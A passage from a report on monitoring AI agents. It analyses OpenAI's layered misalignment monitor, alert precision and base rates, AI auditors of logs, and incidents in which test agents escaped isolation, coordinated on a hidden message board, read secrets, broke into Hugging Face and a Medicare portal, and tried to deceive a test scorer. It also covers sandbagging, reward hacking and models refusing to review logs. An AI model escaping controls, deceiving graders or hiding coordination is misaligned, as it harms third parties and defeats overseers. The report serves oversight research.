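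Adding scores in this way assumes that the signals have separate innocent explanations. But the new haulier in Jakarta would cause both an unfamiliar connection in the manufacturer's log and a first payment to an unknown payee in the bank's log. Unless the correlation system checks for a common cause, perhaps in the supplier register, it will combine two weak signals from one harmless event into a strong false alarm.

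Companies already sell tools that do this within a single organisation. Elastic's Attack Discovery uses a language model to combine alerts from different machines into one account of an attack. Elastic demonstrated it on simulated data modelled on the Hugging Face intrusion, so the demonstration doesn't show how well it would work in a live attack. Elastic also lists signs that an intruder is an agent rather than a person, such as repeating a command that has already succeeded. It recommends using these signs to add context to other alerts, but not blocking anything because of them alone.

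Correlation matters more between organisations and is harder to arrange. The manufacturer and the bank would have to agree on where to send their signals and how to identify the key. They would not need to share their logs, because a fingerprint of the key, a time and a short code for the type of event would be enough to match the signals.

### OpenAI's layered monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI combined several methods to monitor its internal coding agents. The main monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which read everything an agent saw, wrote and did, and reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. Severe cases went to people. The system did not cover about 0.1% of the coding traffic, mostly from unusual or local set-ups.

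Critics objected that a model might not report misconduct by another copy of itself. OpenAI's researchers accepted the risk but thought the most capable model was still the best monitor, partly because the misbehaviour they saw came mainly from overeagerness to complete tasks. They also had other monitors, including older models, read the same sessions. This gives some protection against a fault in one model, though models from the same company may share faults through their training.

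The system focused on coding and gave less attention to research workloads. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it aimed to monitor all workloads in which a model has tools and to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning finding. The most severe alerts now reach people on duty at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

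By October, the monitor had four automated layers, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) numbers from 0 to 3:

- Layer 0: activation probes
- Layer 1: a model-based reviewer
- Layer 2: an investigative agent
- Layer 3: an automated investigation

People then respond to the results. The probe comes first because it takes little enough compute to run on everything, while an investigation may involve many calls to a model.

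Suppose a coding agent uploads a file to an unfamiliar address. In this type of system, a probe might flag the step, and a reviewer might read the session and find no instruction to upload anything. An investigative agent could then look up who owns the address, and a wider investigation could search for other sessions that used it. If the address belonged to a contractor, the case could be closed without alerting a human.

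As in the two-stage design described earlier, a problem that the lower layers miss may never reach the better ones. OpenAI therefore also sends on a random 5% of the activity that raised no flag, which lets it estimate how many problems it misses. If the lower layers leave 99,000 sessions unflagged, the sample contains 4,950 of them. If a closer check finds four bad sessions in the sample, the best estimate for all 99,000 is 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80 bad sessions.

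Even if the check finds no bad sessions in the sample, the system may have missed several dozen. If 60 of the unflagged sessions were bad, a 5% sample would have about a 5% chance of containing none of them (0.95 to the power of 60). For very rare problems, the company would need a larger sample or results from many days. Sampling also means that a session with a low score may still be read, and any misses it uncovers can help to improve the probes. It can't reveal a problem that the closer check fails to recognise, or one in a session that never entered the system.

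OpenAI's safety document for Astra, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, describes the model's own alignment as the main protection against harm from misalignment in a large public release. It describes the main value of monitoring as greater visibility into misbehaviour.

### Before, during or after the action

The same method can have very different effects depending on when it runs. Checking payments against a spending limit can block a payment, interrupt a task after the payment has been made, or reveal the overspending in an audit the following year.

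| Timing | Delay | Cost | Ability to prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | The agent waits for each check | Low for rules, high if a language model reviews every call | Can stop the action itself |
| During a task | Seconds to about an hour | Continuous screening, plus staff on call | Can stop later steps |
| After a task | Minutes to months | Low for a sample, very high for a full reconstruction | Can limit the damage and prevent a repeat |

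OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode that screens some actions before they run. When a tool call needs elevated permissions, another model reviews it and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm. Other calls run without this review.

When screening happens during a task, some actions will take effect before anyone can stop them. Under OpenAI's targets, up to 30 minutes may pass before staff receive a notification, and another 30 before they have to pause the work. The freight agent made its booking and received the confirmation in one second. A pause an hour later would have been too late to stop that booking, but it might have prevented many later ones.

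Under OpenAI's March arrangement, review came even later, because the 30 minutes began when the session ended. In a ten-hour session, more than ten hours could pass between a harmful first step and its review. Waiting does let the reviewer see the whole session, so an upload that looks alarming on its own may make sense in light of the agent's later explanation.

A full reconstruction is the slowest and most expensive form of screening. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board that the agents had set up. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to read this material, or about $300 per transcript, including the message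 board. Few companies would pay this for a disputed freight booking. Even after this work, the investigators had doubts about whether the AI's account of the other agents was accurate.

### What a receiving organisation can do alone

A receiving organisation can apply fixed rules, sequence rules and baselines to its own logs without help from the developer or the operator. Elastic's advice for companies that may face an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face consists largely of such rules. They apply to the programs, passwords and connections on the company's machines, so they work whether the intruder is a person or an agent, and whichever model the agent uses.

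The organisation can also have a language model read its logs, although it may depend on another AI developer to do so. After the intrusion, the safety filters of commercial models blocked the attack material in Hugging Face's evidence, so the company used its own analysis agents instead. A model that reads only the receiving organisation's logs also lacks the agent's instruction and chain of thought, so it can be used to assess what happened to the system but has little evidence of why it happened.

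The broker in Singapore can therefore notice that account 5512 has made eighteen bookings in a day, that a login came from a new country, or that someone has asked to send a refund to an unfamiliar bank account. It still can't check a booking against the agent's spending limit unless the manufacturer includes the limit in the token or sends its own warning.

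## What have logs and alerts caught and missed in real incidents?

In the best-documented case so far, the receiving organisation was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 it found intruders in its systems and concluded that they were AI agents, but it couldn't tell whose. The agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI had much fuller records of what they had done and had already received two alerts about the tests they came from, but it didn't realise until 20 July that its agents were responsible.

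The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox without direct internet access, and left out some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

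| Date in 2026 (UTC) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Alert about a scan of the internal network; the test continues | |
| 5 July | Alert after a server outage; staff take the server offline | |
| 7–8 July | Cyber tests resume and agents reach the internet | |
| 11 July | No alert | Agents first obtain data from a live system |
| 13 July | No alert | The agents' activity ends; staff detect the intrusion on about this day |
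| 16 July | | Public disclosure, with the source unknown |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data is affected | |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual use of internal accounts; staff stop the tests | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials and get in touch | Staff confirm that the evidence matches |
| 21 July | Public disclosure | |

### The alerts before the break-in

An ordinary cybersecurity tool raised the alert of 27 June after it detected a search of the internal network for open connections. Responders traced the search to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also found that the agents were using an internal software package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The alert was correct and the investigation found the right cause, but the staff on call then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

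The report doesn't explain this advice. One plausible reason is that a test of hacking ability is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the responders may have thought the test was working as intended. Other early signs had appeared in late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.

The alert of 5 July was partly due to luck. The agents had used the package server so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. While restoring it, staff found signs of an intrusion, including an administrator account that nobody had authorised. By then the agents had had administrator access for almost nine days. They might have kept it for longer if they had put less strain on the server.

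Responders took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the software flaw to the manufacturer. This would have been a sound response to an ordinary break-in, but it dealt only with the weaknesses the agents had used and left them free to look for others once the tests resumed. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not understand the message board's significance at the time. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after a rebuilt server had come online.

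OpenAI's report describes no further alert until 19 July. The whole of the break-in at Hugging Face falls within that gap.

### What Hugging Face could see

According to OpenAI's reconstruction, the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week". If that means Monday or later, the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for at least two days.

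Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through the signals from its security logs, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. This is the correlation method described in the previous section. The case is better evidence for it than Elastic's demonstration on simulated data, because the attack was real and the defenders did not expect it.

Detection was less successful on timing. The agents moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes any day of the week, which suggests this didn't reliably happen before.

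By Monday, most of the attack was over. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions that Hugging Face reconstructed for each day:

| Day | Reconstructed actions |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 |

The total is about 17,600 actions, including the agents' preparations elsewhere before the first breach. The agents took 44% of these actions on Saturday, an average of more than five a minute. METR found in OpenAI's records that the agents' messages to one another also peaked that day, so two separate sets of logs show the same peak in the attack.

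Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), which draws on Hugging Face's account. Failures can help a defender notice an attack, since few legitimate customers produce thousands of them in a weekend, but they also make it harder to find the actions that succeeded. Hugging Face warned that agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". It ran its own analysis agents over the full log to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The analysis used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on the company's own machines, so the log, which contained stolen credentials, never left its systems.

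Detection may not have ended the attack. METR found that many of the agents' runs stopped at the same time early on 12 July, but could not establish why. Hugging Face closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials, which would have hindered a return. But the fall in activity after Saturday may have been due more to OpenAI's test runs ending.

Hugging Face's records also showed little about who was responsible. In its disclosure, the company wrote that it did not know which model had powered the agents. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls this the victim's view and notes that OpenAI later supplied the information Hugging Face lacked. The motive was even harder to determine from outside. METR concluded from the transcripts that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked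 so that they could deceive it. An investigator with only Hugging Face's log would have had good reason to suspect a criminal or a foreign government.

### How the two inquiries became one

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. This was three days before either company knew that OpenAI's agents had caused the intrusion.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's cybersecurity tool flagged unusual activity by accounts belonging to the package server. The alert had no apparent connection with Hugging Face. Agents in new test runs were breaking into OpenAI's infrastructure. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that raised the alert.

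While investigating, OpenAI found that the agents had been storing files in a user's account at an outside service, which its report calls Organization 1. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among these files and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Three details then matched:

- **Credentials:** Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response.
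- **A hostname:** The network name of OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.
- **A third party's account:** Both companies had come across the same account at Organization 1.

The agents had found some Hugging Face users' credentials on the open internet, where another attacker could have found them too, so the credentials alone would not have proved that the two incidents were the same. The hostname was stronger evidence because it belonged to OpenAI, and the shared account made a coincidence very unlikely. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies the exchange about the credentials as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

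People made this match by comparing information, although some of the evidence had been available to software for days. Credentials taken from Hugging Face were on the agents' message board, on OpenAI's server, 26 minutes after the first breach. A program that searched the server for other companies' credentials might have found them that morning. Hugging Face had the hostname by 20 July, but OpenAI's report doesn't establish when Hugging Face obtained it or whether anyone there recognised it as OpenAI's. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say that Hugging Face had contained the threat, and the FBI had been alerted, well before OpenAI noticed.

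Even the combined evidence was incomplete. On 11 September, the founders of the start-up Parse learned that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June. While investigating, they found a large collection of traces from the July attack on a public web service where the agents had left them. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how they and several other researchers decoded more than 80,000 pieces of it. Hugging Face had not known about the collection. It confirmed that the material matched its own evidence and that it had revoked the credentials in it. For over two months, anyone who knew where to look could have read the collection.

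### Why it took so long

OpenAI got no warning during the attack because its screening had gaps. As the previous section described, the monitor that read its agents' chains of thought concentrated on coding. The research tests relied mainly on general security tools, which detect network scans, failed servers and odd account activity but do not read what an agent writes about its plans. These agents wrote a great deal, and OpenAI found that they were "highly explicit" in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the scorer. A reviewer reading those texts between 8 and 11 July would have found plenty of evidence of this.

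Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test. This is fair for the days of the attack, but it leaves out two earlier alerts that led responders to the misbehaving agents, one on 27 June, two weeks before the first breach, and one on 5 July, more than five days before it. People drew the wrong conclusions from these alerts, and better detection would not have corrected that.

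OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out severe alerts might not have stopped the test in June. Responders who believed that network scanning was a normal part of a hacking test could have dismissed the alert well within that limit. OpenAI's plan to define in advance which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, addresses the problem more directly. Under such a rule, staff would have had to escalate the incident because of the message board alone.

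Nothing linked the companies' records, which explains the week-long gap from about 13 to 20 July. With an agent identifier like the one described earlier for the freight booking, Hugging Face would have known whom to call. But these agents were evading the controls around them, so an identifier they had to attach themselves would have been unreliable. A public register of the servers through which developers run their agents might have worked better, because Hugging Face already had the hostname in its evidence.

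An earlier match would probably have done little for Hugging Face, which had lost its data by then. The misjudged alerts probably mattered most there, because they came early enough to prevent the attack. An earlier match could have helped OpenAI more. The agents that broke into its infrastructure on 19 July used material left behind by earlier agents, and a warning on 14 July would have given staff several days to find and remove it.

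### Would the present monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The dates make this possible. The agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, and the first confirmed breach came at 04:38 on 11 July. To give more than a day's warning, the monitor had to page the team before 04:38 on 10 July, about 52 hours after the agents reached the internet. If the breach is instead counted from the morning of 10 July, when the agents tested Hugging Face users' credentials, the deadline is about 19 hours earlier.

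The number of agents also supports the claim that a monitor reading all the transcripts would have flagged something. METR found that over 50 agents had joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message on the evening of 8 July. If the monitor had only a 5% chance of flagging each agent's transcript, its chance of flagging at least one of 50 would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. With a 1% chance per transcript, it would still be 39%. The claim is still plausible, but these figures are too high because they assume that each transcript is an independent chance. The agents ran on a few related models, so a monitor that missed one agent's behaviour would often miss the others' too.

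It's harder to know whether that would have been useful. OpenAI made this judgement after studying the incident in detail, and it acknowledges in its report that hindsight improved its retrospective searches for this kind of behaviour. A monitor whose designers know what happened has an advantage over one facing something new. OpenAI also gives no count of the other pages the monitor would have sent in the same period. If staff had received forty a day about hacking tests, they could easily have dismissed the important one, much as the alert of 27 June was dismissed. METR's inquiry did not check the statements in OpenAI's report.

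In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that Codex's auto-review mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested from the incident. But those runs were already known to be bad, so this result is also weak evidence of how the mode performs on ordinary work.

A more convincing test would add incidents that the monitor's designers had never seen to several weeks of normal logs, then count both the incidents the monitor found and the alerts it raised. Outsiders should choose the incidents. OpenAI could also publish how the monitor performs on the records of a very different case involving its agents in Australia a few weeks earlier.

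### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia, and obtained both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

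OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later. It found the case in a review of past training and test runs, which it began after the Hugging Face incident. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, after another 29 days. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it about 35 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

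Better screening at OpenAI could have shortened only the first 54 days. The remaining delays came from people deciding what to report, choosing an address and passing the message on. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI has admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and promised to work with the government on how developers should disclose such incidents.

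Services Australia appears to have learned of the breach from the email, not from its own logs. OpenAI reported that its agent had read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file on the server. A comparison with normal behaviour might have picked up the unexpected new file. But one agent's brief visit is much harder to notice than thousands of attempts by 700 agents, and the logs that caught the attack on Hugging Face might well have missed this breach.

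OpenAI has continued to find incidents through the review that uncovered the Medicare case. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by late September the company had named four Australian agencies whose sites its models had accessed in June. *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) mentions a later notice about a sixth government site and OpenAI's estimate that reviewing its agents' activity costs more than $500,000 a day. Few operators could afford to search their old logs on this scale, so the number of known incidents depends partly on who can pay to look for them.

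### Other developers' incidents

Google's case involved an additional organisation, the security firm Irregular, which was testing Gemini models in May 2026 in an exercise that was supposed to stay off the open internet. The set-up was apparently misconfigured, and the models broke into three real companies' servers. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that they did not retrieve any information. Google confirmed the case in September. Fischer and Presta write that the company waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. Google may therefore have learned of the break-ins only in July, about two months after the test.

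Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, which makes it harder to notify the people at risk because they include anyone who downloaded it. Meta also confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, as CNN reported in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

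In the espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025, the agents were doing what their users wanted. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and over the next ten days traced the extent of the operation, closed accounts and notified affected organisations "as appropriate". Anthropic was well placed to notice because the group's requests against many targets passed through its systems, while each target could see only the requests that reached its own. The transcripts were not fully reliable as evidence of damage, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work.

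The table compares these cases with Hugging Face. A dash marks a point that it leaves open.

| Incident | Who noticed, and from whose records | Time from action to discovery | When the affected party was told | When the public was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, from its own security logs | About two days or more | It already knew of the intrusion; it learned of OpenAI's role on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
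| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI, from its own records of past runs | Up to 54 days | 10 September, after 83 days | September 2026 |
| Gemini and three companies, May 2026 | — | Perhaps two months | — | September 2026 |
| Anthropic's four incidents | — | — | — | 30 July to 9 September 2026 |
| Meta and one company | — | — | — | August 2026 |
| Espionage through Claude, 2025 | Anthropic, from its own records of customers' use | — | During the ten days after detection, in some cases | November 2025 |

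Only three rows record who noticed the problem, so any pattern is tentative. In two of them, the developer found the problem in its own records, and the affected organisations relied on the developer to warn them. Hugging Face noticed the attack itself, but the attack was unusually noisy and the company already had an AI-assisted detection system. A typical small company, such as the freight broker in Singapore, would have fewer clues and would lack the same means of interpreting them.

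The two cases involving OpenAI also suggest that discovery and notification need separate remedies. Hugging Face knew about its intrusion for days before it learned who was behind it. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told the agency. A faster monitor would not have shortened either delay. Hugging Face's case needed a way to connect the two companies' evidence, and the Medicare case needed an earlier decision to tell the agency.

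The table leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered, so it can't show how often agents enter other organisations' systems or what share of such actions monitors catch. This also makes the delays look shorter than they are. By 5 December 2026, an incident from 19 June could have a delay of at most 169 days. A similar incident that takes two years to come to light won't appear in any such comparison until 2028.

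The record also leaves out incidents that labs have not yet disclosed. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been one of the few AI labs without a disclosed security lapse. This table would have omitted Google in August, although its models had broken into three companies three months earlier.

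## How often are the alerts wrong?

Even with a good monitor, nearly all of a company's alerts may be false if prohibited sessions are rare. A small error rate across a huge number of harmless sessions can produce more alerts than all the prohibited sessions combined.

### From base rate to precision

Three numbers determine what share of alerts are correct. The base rate, p, is the share of all sessions that are prohibited. The detection rate, d, is the share of prohibited sessions that trigger an alert. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless sessions that trigger one.

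Out of N sessions, Np are prohibited, and the monitor flags Npd of them. The remaining N(1 − p) are harmless, and the monitor flags N(1 − p)f of those. Precision is the number of correct alerts divided by the number of all alerts. N cancels out, which leaves:

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a large company's agents run a million sessions a day and 100 of these are prohibited, so p is 0.01%. The monitor catches 98% of prohibited sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it raises 98 correct alerts and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. Its precision is 98 ÷ 10,097, or just under 1%. If each alert took ten minutes to check, the company would need about 210 people working eight-hour days.

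A better detection rate would hardly help, because catching all 100 prohibited sessions would raise precision only from 0.97% to 0.99%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a hundredth of its present level, for half the alerts to be correct.

The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging a test by its accuracy and ignoring how rare the thing it looks for is. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to software that detects break-ins. He imagined a computer system that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from attacks. For two-thirds of its alarms to be correct, a detector that caught every attack record could wrongly flag only one harmless record in 100,000.

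The table shows how much depends on the base rate. The detection rate is 98% throughout.

| Share of sessions that are prohibited | Precision if f is 1% | Precision if f is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 69% |
| 1 in 50 | 67% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.2% |

Researchers need many bad examples to measure a detection rate, so their test sets tend to resemble the upper rows. If 95% of a monitor's alerts were correct in a balanced test, as few as 0.2% could be correct in daily use, even with no change to the monitor.

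Few people have measured the base rate for real agents. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from Transluce, the research organisation that published the work. Severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission appeared in 1.9% of the public sessions and 0.0% of Transluce's. Severe cases of an agent overstating its success appeared in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. A monitor whose alerts are mostly right in one organisation could therefore be mostly wrong in another, even though both use agents to write code.

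These rates include the judge's own mistakes. If p is the true rate, d is the share of real cases the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless sessions it wrongly flags, then the share of sessions it flags is a = pd + (1 − p)f, so p = (a − f) / (d − f). If a judge caught 98% of cases and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions, a measured rate of 1.9% would correspond to a true rate of about 0.9%. Zhang's team designed the judge's instructions to avoid false alarms on severe cases, so the real correction is probably smaller. The number of sessions also limits how low a rate can be measured. Even if the judge found no cases in Transluce's 3,671 sessions, the true rate could be as high as 0.08%, eight times the rate in the million-session example.

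### A second check, and shared mistakes

The company could run a second check on every session that the first one flags. Suppose the second check catches 95% of prohibited sessions and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would then keep about 93 of the 98 correct alerts and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Precision would rise to about 48%, and reviewing the alerts would take four people instead of 210, but the company would miss about seven prohibited sessions instead of two.

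This result assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. But the harmless sessions that reach the second check have already looked suspicious once, and are likely to be harder to judge than ordinary ones. The table shows how the result changes if the second check repeats more of the first check's mistakes.

| Share of the first check's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms left | Precision |
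|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 100 | 48% |
| 5% | 500 | 16% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 3% |

In every row, the second check could have a false-alarm rate of 1% across all harmless sessions, so the company could not tell from the check's general test results which row applies.

Two language models reading the same log may share faults from their training, and they lack the same facts. If the log doesn't show that the manufacturer has approved the new haulier in Jakarta, both may flag the connection to it. They can also miss the same problems. Hall and Thompson quote METR's investigators, who warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. Two reviewers with this tendency could both accept the same bad excuse.

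Two models can agree and both be wrong, so their agreement rate doesn't establish how often their alerts are wrong. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents worked on machine-learning tasks that contained an optional shortcut, and a Claude model and a GPT model each judged whether the agents had cheated. For seven agent models, the two judges agreed on between 87% and 98% of runs. Two judges that were each right 97% of the time and made independent mistakes would agree on about 94% of runs. Two less accurate judges could agree just as often if they shared some of their mistakes. To tell these cases apart, people would have to establish the right answer for a sample of runs and count how often both judges were wrong.

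A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence, such as the supplier register.

### How errors grow over long tasks

Some monitors check each action separately, so they have many chances to be wrong about a single task. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and its mistakes are independent, a harmless task of 100 actions has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of raising at least one false alarm. To reduce that chance to 1%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 10,000.

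Actions within a task are seldom independent, though. If the freight agent contacts the new haulier 100 times, a rule that wrongly flags the first call will probably flag all of them. In the extreme case, the monitor flags every action in 1% of harmless tasks and none in the rest. Its error rate per action is still 1%, but only 1% of tasks have a false alarm, compared with 63% if the errors were independent. The number of false alarms still averages one per task, but a reviewer can dismiss a hundred alerts with one cause much faster than a hundred separate ones.

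A company can find out where it stands between these extremes by counting how many of a set of harmless 100-action tasks raised an alert. If 20% did, the chance of a false alert in a 100-action task would be the same as for about 22 independent actions.

Published error rates are therefore hard to compare unless they refer to the same unit. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes a monitor that scores each whole run between 0 and 1. METR sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of innocent runs. This fixes the false-alarm rate in advance, and the evaluation measures only the detection rate. The tasks would take a person between two minutes and four hours, and a threshold chosen on such runs may produce many more false alarms when an agent works for several days.

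### AI models as auditors of agents' logs

Hall and Thompson's pilot study of October 2026 tested how well AI models can find misconduct in other models' logs. It used MALT, a METR collection of logs from agents attempting software and research tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of the logs for misbehaviour. Five models read the logs: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

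With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, gives 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging. The sandbagging figure is a less certain guide to real misconduct because researchers typically produced these cases by instructing a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. A model that held back without being told to might leave different traces.

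OpenTools also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 correct alerts, which means 40% of alerts are correct. With a detection rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, that ratio implies that about 3.3% of the cases checked should be flagged. In the million-session example, where 0.01% of sessions are prohibited, the same auditor would raise about 50,000 false alarms and 98 correct alerts, or roughly 510 false alarms for each correct alert.

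Hall and Thompson conclude that these models cannot feasibly catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is on average. The second conclusion holds for fairly common behaviour. But if a behaviour occurs in 0.01% of sessions, an uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate is ten times as large as the rate the auditor is trying to estimate.

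In the study, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 unexpectedly refused to review the logs. The researchers suspect that a different prompt would have prevented this, but an operator whose monitor sometimes refuses still needs a rule for handling the sessions it doesn't review.

Alerts can be much more reliable when they rest on a fact that someone can trace. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) looked for agents that had gamed a test. All 14 flags against one model, Sonnet, and all 49 against another, GPT-Sol, were upheld. In 55 of these 63 cases, the agent had written down a required result without any computation or source for it in the run. Checking for a source is close to a yes-or-no question, unlike judging an agent's intentions. Gaming was also common in these tests (roughly 10% to 20% for Sonnet, depending on how well it scored), which makes high precision easier to achieve. The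 figures don't show how many gamed runs went undetected, and some runs received no verdict, mostly because the agent had produced no matching output to trace.

An auditor's training can also create false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they rewarded it for how alarming its findings were, or simply for identifying a planted behaviour, it learned to invent findings or state conclusions it had not established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model. They also needed to include models with nothing to hide in the training. In the best version, these models made up half the material, and the auditor scored 99.6 out of 100 on avoiding false accusations. A company that rewards its human reviewers by the number of problems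 they report might see similar false alarms.

### OpenAI's monitor on real work

OpenAI tests its layered internal monitor on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and separately audits current internal traffic. Recorded incidents can help measure the detection rate, but they provide little evidence about false alarms on ordinary work, as with the replayed runs from the Hugging Face attack. An audit of live traffic can provide that evidence and may also reveal new kinds of misconduct.

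Early results from live traffic suggest a far lower false-alarm rate than the 5% used in research. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor had raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in tens of millions of agent runs by March 2026. Even if all of these were false and there were only ten million runs, the false-alarm rate at that severity would be 0.01%, the rate the company in the example would need for half its alerts to be correct. The figure leaves out less severe alerts, which people or software still have to sort.

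A monitor can also raise few alerts because it misses much of what it should flag. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure misses on real traffic, but reported that its monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently. This is reassuring about conduct obvious enough for a busy employee to notice, but much less reassuring about subtler conduct.

OpenAI also provides alerts to customers who build on its models. Its guide for them, *Misalignment monitoring*, advises treating an alert's category as a concern to investigate. The alert may not include a reason. Even if it reports that OpenAI paused a request, the agent may not have stopped, and its earlier actions may not have been reversed. The alerts are also not a complete audit history. A German manufacturer that received one about its freight agent would still need its own tool records to decide whether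 the alert was false.

### What banks' experience adds

Banks have screened payments for money laundering for decades, and they too must find rare offences among very large numbers of legitimate transactions. Industry articles often put the share of alerts that are false at 90% to 95% or more, usually without citing a study that readers could check.

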